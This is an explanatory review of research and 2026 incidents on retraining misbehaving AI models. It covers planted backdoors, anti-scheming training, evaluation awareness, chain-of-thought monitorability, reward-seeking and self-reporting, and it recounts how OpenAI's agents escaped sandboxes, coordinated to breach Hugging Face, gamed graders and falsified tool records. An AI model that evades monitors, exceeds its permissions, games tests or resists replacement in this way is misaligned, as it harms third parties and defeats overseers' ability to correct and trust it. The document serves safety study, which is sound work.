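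They corrected the model using 1,000 questions that contained similar hints, so the training covered the real trigger. They compared supervised fine-tuning with a common form of reinforcement learning and with a new method, PEARL. PEARL takes bad answers the misbehaving model has already given, cuts them off at various points, and rewards the model for recovering from there. The table shows how often the corrected models followed the hint right after correction and again after two kinds of further training.

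| Correction | Immediately | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning both looked successful at first, but the cheating nearly doubled after unrelated training. This supports the warning that later training can override training against scheming. It doesn't prove that the planted habit remained hidden in the model, because the model followed hints fairly often even before it was trained to cheat and may have been drifting back toward its original behavior. The last column shows a harsher test than most developers would face, since it involves teaching the model to cheat again.

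He and colleagues also planted a broader fault by training the same model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. These answers had no single trigger, so the researchers corrected the model with general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but the rate rose to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning examples barely revived the fault.

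In a 4-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating, and ordinary reinforcement learning on its own failed completely. PEARL's approach would still suit a developer with detailed records of caught attempts, because the developer could start the model partway through an attempt and reward it for stopping or reporting what had happened. However, He and colleagues had a misbehaving model that would produce bad answers on demand, and they did not test the method with only three bad answers.

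### Planted habits and acquired goals

Planting a behavior can damage a model in ways that a test for the behavior doesn't detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. In general conversation, these models scored about 86% as well as the original model, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues studied how well tools could uncover planted behaviors, and did not test retraining. But if planting has disrupted a model, later training might remove the behavior partly by restoring the model to its usual state. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises the related concern that training on a narrow set of examples leaves obvious marks on a model's internal activity, which might make planted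 behaviors a poor guide to natural ones.

A goal that a model acquired by itself would probably last longer than a planted habit. Researchers usually plant the habit in a short period at the end of training, and nothing else the model does depends on it. A goal that developed over months of training might be tied to the abilities that make the model useful. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models trained to behave well. Later harmless training eroded the good behavior much less in a model that had learned it partly during midtraining, an earlier stage, than in one that had learned it from fine-tuning alone. If bad behavior works the same way, a developer that corrects a scheming model with a little fine-tuning would be covering a deeply learned disposition with one that is easier to erode.

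A model that really schemes might also protect its goal by behaving well until training ends, which is called deceptive alignment. The models in *Sleeper Agents* produced such reasoning because their training examples contained it. Most of the behaviors planted in later experiments, such as insulting the user or answering in Spanish, involve no plan.

But a planted habit may be harder to train away than a goal the model picked up by accident. Its trigger can be an arbitrary tag that never appears in ordinary training, so that training doesn't act on the habit directly. The researchers may also have reinforced it with hundreds of thousands of consistent examples. An accidental goal might be weaker and less consistent, and it would probably affect many kinds of work, which would give a developer more chances to notice it and more varied examples to train against.

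Planted models are also trained to misbehave first and corrected afterward, while a production model might still be rewarded during correction for the behavior that led to the problem. In the invented case, the engineers might penalize the three flaws while other tasks still reward the model for leaving out awkward tests. The group that planted the 15 behaviors suggests alternating the two kinds of training in future experiments, so that the pressure to misbehave continues while the model is being corrected.

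## Experiments that retrain frontier models against their own misbehavior

Researchers who plant a bad behavior in a model know what triggers it, so they can check whether retraining removed it. They have no such check for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) that developed its faults during ordinary training. If the measured rate of misbehavior falls, the model may have improved, but it may also have become better at recognizing tests or stopped writing down its plans. Each experiment's value therefore depends on how the researchers tried to rule out these other explanations.

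### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research made the best-known attempt to train scheming out of production models. They started with the deployed versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the target as covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. This is a simpler fault than scheming. Hobbhahn explained that models then didn't pursue coherent hidden goals across different situations, so the researchers tested for deception in scenarios of perhaps five to ten steps.

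The method, called deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. These principles told the model to take no covert actions, to report any violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it couldn't comply. They also ruled out excuses, such as the idea that a good end justifies deception. The training had four steps:

1. The researchers put the principles in the model's prompt and had it work through the training scenarios.
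2. They kept the runs in which the model acted honestly and also reasoned about the principles.
3. They trained the model to imitate those runs, with the principles removed from the prompt.
4. They used reinforcement learning on similar scenarios and rewarded the model only for its actions, ignoring its reasoning.

The training scenarios covered one narrow kind of covert action. Each gave the model a rule and a task it could finish only by breaking that rule. The right response was to refuse and explain the problem. Because a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical scenarios in which it could resolve the conflict honestly and had to complete the task.

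They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that different researchers had built independently. The evaluations included more than 180 environments and covered faults such as sabotage, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Training on narrow scenarios carried over to quite different ones, somewhat better than Hobbhahn had expected.

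About six people spent several days reading the model's reasoning in every flagged run, and counted only the runs in which it clearly intended to deceive. This standard excludes accidents, but it could also make a model look better if the model merely stopped stating its intentions. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double every figure, both before and after training, so the strict standard probably doesn't explain the improvement.

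Some of the rare remaining failures were serious. Sometimes the model reasoned as if it had never seen the principles, and sometimes it cited the rule against lying and lied anyway. Very occasionally it invented a principle requiring it to lie.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use. On an internal OpenAI test, which includes cases such as ChatGPT claiming to have improved a user's code when it hadn't, training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others, and it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. But these conversations are closer to what a developer would see if it kept the model in service.

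The researchers also tried the anti-scheming training on a model with a planted goal. They first taught o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in invented scenarios. After the anti-scheming training, the model was much less likely to sabotage GPT-5, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterward. The researchers could still find situations in which it acted secretly, but far fewer.

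The correction lasted fairly well when the researchers trained a corrected model further on coding, using more than 100 times the compute of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of about 9%. The model cited the principles in 65.8% of runs, down from 81.5%, and it more often decided that finishing the task mattered more than being honest.

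Hobbhahn considers this the easy version of the problem, because no one had prompted or trained the models to resist correction, whereas Anthropic had in *Sleeper Agents*. A developer that catches its model scheming might face the harder version.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could explain some of the improvement in o3 and o4-mini, because a model that had learned to be honest only in tests would also have scored well.

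The training made the models mention tests more often. Before training, o3 wrote in about 2% of runs that it was being tested for honesty or alignment, and afterward both models did so in about 5%. To find out whether such thoughts affected behavior, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed remarks about tests and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Thinking it was in a test therefore made a model more honest, though it still often deceived people.

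The increase in awareness is too small to explain the whole improvement. If the share of runs in which o3 mentioned a test rose by three percentage points, and all of those extra runs would otherwise have involved deception, awareness would account for only three of the 12.6 points by which o3's rate fell. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness explains some of the reduction but very probably not all of it. However, the researchers could count awareness only when the models wrote it down, and they ignored ambiguous remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation.

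Ordinary training can increase models' awareness of being tested much more. The share of o3's runs that mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of its training in coding and other abilities, before any safety training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% on the same strict measure, and Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the model's test results. He worries that a highly aware model would also recognize anti-scheming training, which would then reward it for giving the expected answers.

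OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. The researchers compared a version of o3 from before its alignment training with the released version, and found that the effect of that training varied widely between tests.

One test gives the model an impossible coding task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. Metagaming barely fell in this test, from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. In another test, the model learns that a high score will prevent its release. Metagaming rose there from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. The greatest improvement was in a test that pushes the model to falsify records, where misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. Even here, OpenAI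 couldn't tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

These results should worry a developer that plans to retrain a model on a few caught attempts. Developers turn misbehavior they catch in real use into new tests, then adjust their models until the scores improve. OpenAI warns that this may repeatedly favor models that reason well about oversight.

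### Penalizing the reasoning itself

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which training a model against a monitor made the monitor useless for detecting cheating. They penalized the model when the monitor flagged its reasoning as a plan to cheat. The penalty helped at first, but with more training the model still cheated and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

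OpenAI and Apollo tried to avoid this by ignoring the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. But they had chosen the examples for the model to imitate partly based on the reasoning in them, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that this put some pressure on the model's reasoning.

Even before the anti-scheming training, o3's reasoning was hard to interpret. Hobbhahn and his colleagues had access to it for about six months. It used ordinary words in strange ways and left out connecting phrases. One transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. The model might consider deceiving someone, guess what a grader wanted, consider the honest choice, and then act without making clear which thought had led to the action.

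In newer models, the chain of thought may be an even less reliable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

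Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behavior when the model is also less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, but it concludes that developers need ways of checking alignment beyond the chain of thought.

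The overview doesn't say what caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the model several times. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If they are right, a developer could avoid training on a model's chain of thought and still lose it as a check by changing the model's design.

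### Good behavior that depends on the grader

Researchers can also test a model's motive without relying on what it writes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically, so training has nothing to correct.

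The researchers distinguished between these two possibilities by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

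Both copies then took the same test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training, neither of which had received safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
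|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was usually honest when it believed honesty would earn a high score, and usually dishonest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. A developer that tested the model only when it believed graders reward honesty would have thought it quite trustworthy.

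The researchers also measured harmless choices, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. For these they compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't change by many percentage points. The gap is

Δ = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ is how often the model makes a choice when it believes the grader wants it and another party doesn't, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. On this scale, the gap in the promise test rose from about 0.75 for the early checkpoint to about 4.2 for the late one. For the harmless choices, the average gap over 14 coding tests also grew during o3's training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties,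 such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

If a reward-seeking model plants a flaw and its developer penalizes it, the model may learn only that graders now penalize such flaws in that setting. Højmark and colleagues see preliminary support for this in the earlier anti-scheming experiments, where training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. In the hypothetical case, the engineers could test this by giving copies of the retrained model opposite beliefs about what graders reward and seeing whether any of them planted flaws again.

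This check would have limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and they don't show how reward-seeking the released model was. The researchers had to adjust the invented documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so a developer that found no gap couldn't tell whether the model was aligned or the method had failed. The researchers also warn that more capable models might notice the change to their beliefs and suppress behavior that would reveal their preferences.

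Reward hacking may make models depend more on graders. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where cheating paid off. This training increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks could also misbehave in unrelated ways. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts produced good behavior in chat-style tests, but misbehavior persisted when the model worked as an agent. A developer that retrains a coding agent after catching it committing sabotage therefore shouldn't rely on chat-style tests alone to judge whether the retraining worked.

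Cheating doesn't always spread in this way. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 during its capability training and found no such misbehavior, although o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that period. Højmark and colleagues add that a developer can partly prevent the spread by changing the training instructions so they no longer conflict with the behavior that earns rewards. This can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

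### Training a model to report itself

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, tried to make a model reveal its misbehavior, whereas most retraining tries to prevent it. They gave the model a tool for reporting scheming and trained it to use the tool whenever it did something covert, a method they call self-incrimination. They expected this habit to be easier to instill than honesty or a new goal, because it ties one small action to the misbehavior.

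The researchers built 45 artificial environments in which each model was instructed to pursue a hidden side task while completing a user's task. After filtering, they had about 400 contrasting pairs of runs for each model. A labeler that knew the side task identified every action that contributed to it, and the researchers inserted a report next to each one. They then trained each model to imitate the edited runs. They call the data on-policy because each model produced its own runs, although the models did not write the reports.

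The main measure was the chance that an attack would succeed without detection:

P(attack succeeds) × P(undetected, given that it succeeds).

Across 15 test environments, this chance fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models almost never reported themselves during harmless work. Self-reporting did better than a separate GPT-4.1 monitor, even when the researchers allowed that monitor to flag 5% of harmless runs. Monitors trained on the same data still did worse than self-reporting. The monitors missed 38 to 46% of the attacks that the models themselves reported.

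Self-reporting doesn't change a model's goals, so the developer must be able to act on a report before the damage is done. But the developer also keeps getting clear evidence of misbehavior, which it might lose if it trained the model to stop misbehaving. The alternatives also had worse side effects. Training GPT-4.1 to ignore malicious side tasks reduced the rate at which it followed harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%.

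In the main tests, the models misbehaved because they were told to, so Lee and colleagues also tried a setting without such instructions. The model manages a company's email, has a general goal of serving American interests, and discovers that an executive is trying to replace it. It can blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. Models trained only on instructed misbehavior also reported themselves in this setting, and undetected attacks became less common as the training set grew from 42 pairs to 131 and then 395. Training models to refuse or ignore malicious instructions transferred less well.

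This transfer is encouraging, but an obvious threat in an inbox is very different from a long-running plan to sabotage a laboratory. The researchers searched for prompts that would defeat each defense and found that none was fully robust, though combining self-reports with a monitor protected best. Self-reporting may also depend on how the model interprets its own actions. In the invented case, a model that treated the missing test as an ordinary shortcut might not report it.

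Other researchers have trained models to confess after finishing a task. One method rewards the confession separately from the main answer, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. Lee and colleagues consider this approach and self-incrimination complementary. Asking the model afterward puts direct pressure on it to be honest but takes extra compute, while self-incrimination works during the task but depends on habit.

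### How many examples a correction takes

Redwood Research guessed that retraining a policy might take hundreds or thousands of examples, and the available figures are in that range. Self-incrimination used about 400 pairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on ten common faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy.

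AI agents did most of the work. In the main experiments, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for small open models, tested them and built on one another's results. The best methods improved the models' performance on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 then created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual program. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on a set of simulated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. For scale, published training programs for two open model families used roughly 300,000 and more than 1.4 million preference comparisons made by humans or machines.

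A small training set can therefore substantially reduce a fault that the developer can measure. The reported improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the agent optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the researchers reported its best attempt. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Larger training sets did not improve the agents' scores, and methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize. Training on several hundred variants of one planted flaw might also fail to generalize. The anti-scheming training did generalize from one narrow kind of scenario, which OpenAI attributes partly to the written principles. A developer with only a few dozen varied examples might therefore do better to use them to teach the model a general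 principle than to penalize it for each one.

Automating the search for a correction could also leave a developer wrongly confident that its model is aligned. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents can produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that nobody notices, even if the agents aren't scheming. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing faults with established tests. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods and excluded those 39. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

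None of these corrections began with only a few real attempts. The researchers could create as many scenarios as they needed, and the misbehavior was common enough for them to see whether it declined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimize against when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They propose, as future work, a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into realistic tests that reliably provoke it without the model recognizing them as tests. This tool would automate much of proliferation.

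Rare sabotage would also be hard to measure after retraining. If a model attempts sabotage in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt, all of which the model could not distinguish from real work.

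## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to misbehaving models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both caught their models working around restrictions or breaking into other organizations' systems. No researcher had planted the behavior, and the companies had to decide what to do with models they were still using, testing or building on. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies' own accounts, which describe the responses in some detail but include few figures on how well the responses worked.

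### A model that OpenAI paused, retrained and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on a public website, because the rules of the benchmark it was working on called for that. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems and got around a security check that had blocked it. It told the user openly what it was doing, and what it said matched its chain of thought.

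OpenAI had limited the model to monitored internal use, and it paused access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving on those evaluations also led to safer behavior in real use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. This training would help less when a model remembers a restriction but disregards it, as the model seems to have done with the security check.

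OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews a whole work session instead of each action separately, since steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. However, the user wants the task finished and may dismiss an alarm too quickly.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the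 command timed out. OpenAI may have judged the severity to be low partly because the connection attempts and the command failed.

The replay is a simple version of the reruns that Redwood Research proposed, with the advantage that it uses situations from real work. But OpenAI notes that a rerun may not repeat the original misbehavior, because the model's outputs vary and the environment is reconstructed imperfectly. If the model behaves well in a rerun, we can't tell from that run whether the monitor would have caught the original action. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how many misaligned actions the reruns produced, and OpenAI didn't publish that number.

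With a small set, even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If the reruns had produced 20 misaligned actions, a monitor that misses 14% of such actions would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. With five actions, a monitor that misses 45% would have had about the same chance. OpenAI could have learned more by running each situation many times with the old safeguards and with the new ones, and comparing the rates.

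The replayed situations also resembled the incidents that had prompted the changes, so the test mainly shows that OpenAI had dealt with failures it already knew about. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often, so the replay results may not apply exactly to the current version. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is mildly reassuring, though the monitor could have missed some.

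### Shutting down the model behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that another of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity abilities of an unreleased research model by running many copies as agents in separate, isolated environments. Some copies found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, also took part.

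OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives dates for the response. In the table, "weights" are a model's numerical parameters, and "inference" means running the model.

| Date | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Investigated an alert about unusual activity and began stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | Blocked the evaluation from running at all, sharply reduced network access, and informed Hugging Face |
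| July 21 | Disclosed its involvement publicly |
| By July 23 | Shut down the known workloads using that family of research models and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it |
| July 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had found later |

OpenAI stopped the evaluation quickly, but took five more days to stop work on the model everywhere and another four to shut down the last checkpoint. A developer that wants to withdraw a model has to know where every copy and descendant is running, and OpenAI apparently had to find out during the emergency. OpenAI then moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. The weights still exist, so researchers could in principle keep studying the model under tight restrictions.

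This model was easier to give up than the one in the invented case, because OpenAI had never meant to release it and only a small number of staff used it for research. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was a product, and OpenAI kept it available. Customers' versions of Sol run with safeguards that the evaluation had left out. In tests after the attack, adding the instructions and surrounding software that customers get reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than a factor of 100 in some cases.

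OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alert to the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 5, after agents overloaded a shared software service, responders took the service offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

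OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. They treated the incident mainly as a software fault. Repairing the fault closed the routes the agents had used but didn't change their tendency to look for others.

After the attack, OpenAI paused frontier model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It made these pauses both because of the attack and because it had early evidence that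 its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework.

### What earlier training had rewarded

OpenAI then searched for the origins of the behavior by using improved monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. Redwood Research had suggested this kind of search.

The search found that training had rewarded similar behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup to reach the original, copied it exactly, and got a high score. In another, an agent had to save a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface gave it no way to set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and was rewarded too. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that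 produced the research model.

Unauthorized communication was more worrying because serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply in that training run, even though the overall rate stayed about the same. OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in which agents used an official tool to work together. Some agents later left notes in shared systems, other agents found the notes and began to cooperate, and training reinforced this behavior.

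These findings point to a problem in the training process, which locking away one model's weights doesn't solve. If the same tasks remain in use, the next model can learn the same habits. Penalizing the attack would not be enough either while other tasks still rewarded similar behavior. On July 19, agents running on another internal model in the same family as Astra used material left over from the attack to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. That model had gone through different later training, so the research model was not the only one that would exploit such an opportunity.

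The evidence that training caused the attack is still incomplete. OpenAI showed that the behavior became more common during training and then appeared in the evaluation, but reported no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reinforcement may have contributed.

The evaluation also contributed to the misbehavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. A developer could reduce the misbehavior by removing impossible tasks, without changing the model. But models will also meet impossible tasks in real use, so the developer would still need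 to teach them to stop.

OpenAI had far more than a few examples, because about 700 agents joined the attack and the search of past training found many related cases. The examples are less varied than that many independent cases would be, since most of the agents shared the same parameters and influenced one another through the same messages. They also include agents that saw the attack being discussed and refused to take part. Pairs of similar agents that made opposite choices are the kind of data Redwood wanted for training probes.

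The early signals more closely resemble the problem of learning from a few catches. Before July 19, OpenAI had a team's observation, a security alert and a damaged software service, but nobody had connected them. It got its large collection of examples only after it recognized the attack and searched its records. The case suggests that recognizing the first example can be harder than finding more, but it doesn't show how much a developer could achieve with only three examples.

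### The new monitors

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored models' chain of thought in many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations involved in the attack. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and for any other use of Astra-class models with tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated reviewers. These classifiers work much like the probes that Redwood Research expects to benefit most from caught attempts.

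OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes stopping the default, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI is also building tools that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

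According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably true, but it is not a fair test of how the monitors would handle the next attack, because OpenAI had made them more sensitive to the kinds of behavior it found in this one.

A smaller incident on September 20 was a better test. An agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half more hours before OpenAI stopped it. The alert came much sooner than in the earlier case, when OpenAI took weeks to recognize the activity. But if it was one of the most severe alerts, the people responsible took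 far longer than the new rule allows.

### Rewarding models for stopping

OpenAI's retraining plan applies more to its future models than to the one it shut down. It is adding reward models, which score an agent's behavior during reinforcement learning, to discourage unsafe actions across many kinds of task. Graders will score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They will reward an agent for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. This gives an honest agent a way to earn a reward on the impossible tasks, where it previously had none.

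Other training will teach models to stay within their original permissions after they discover a new tool or an exposed password, and to distrust instructions from other agents. In the attack, one agent recognized that its task didn't authorize it to harm a real company, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorization. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for when to stop a training run, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one.

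The new rewards have to fit with OpenAI's stated practice of not showing a model's chain of thought to the automated graders used in training. That practice reflects OpenAI's earlier finding that penalizing incriminating reasoning can teach a model to hide it. The new rewards are compatible with this practice if their graders judge only what an agent does and reports, which is enough to detect that it used a stolen password or stopped to ask for help. OpenAI's plan does not specify whether every new reward model will work this way.

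OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to fool the automated graders by erasing or altering the record of what they had done. The models wrote about these attempts very openly in their chain of thought. None of the attempts that OpenAI saw changed the records its graders and monitors use, but a future attempt might. If graders could also read the chain of thought, monitors might lose the evidence that made these attempts so easy to reconstruct. Making an exception here would still be tempting, because the graders would at first recognize many more attempts.

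Keeping the reasoning away from graders doesn't remove all pressure on it. If a monitor's alerts lead researchers to stop a run, adjust the training and try again, they may eventually settle on a model that produces fewer alerts because it writes down less of its reasoning. This pressure resembles discarding a model that fails a test and is much weaker than a penalty in every training step, but it could add up over many runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior both during training and before deployment, which should help it notice such a change.

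### What outside investigators learned about motive

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the attack without taking payment. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chain of thought and let them speak to staff.

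About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13. Within hours, some had worked out a general way to cheat on the evaluation, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the later effort went into making the cheating look legitimate. In their reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share.

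The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI says its own version didn't check how an agent had obtained the answer, so many agents continued the attack for days with no chance of improving their scores. This is a strong example of the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues study. Researchers could investigate such cases by rerunning the agents with accurate information about the scorer to see whether they still join the attack.

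METR and Redwood Research found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a typical example of the most severe cases, an agent submitted harmful code with a misleading description. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what a tool had returned, but the investigators saw only simple, easily noticed tests of this technique. They did not see any agent succeed in changing the original records of the agents' actions.

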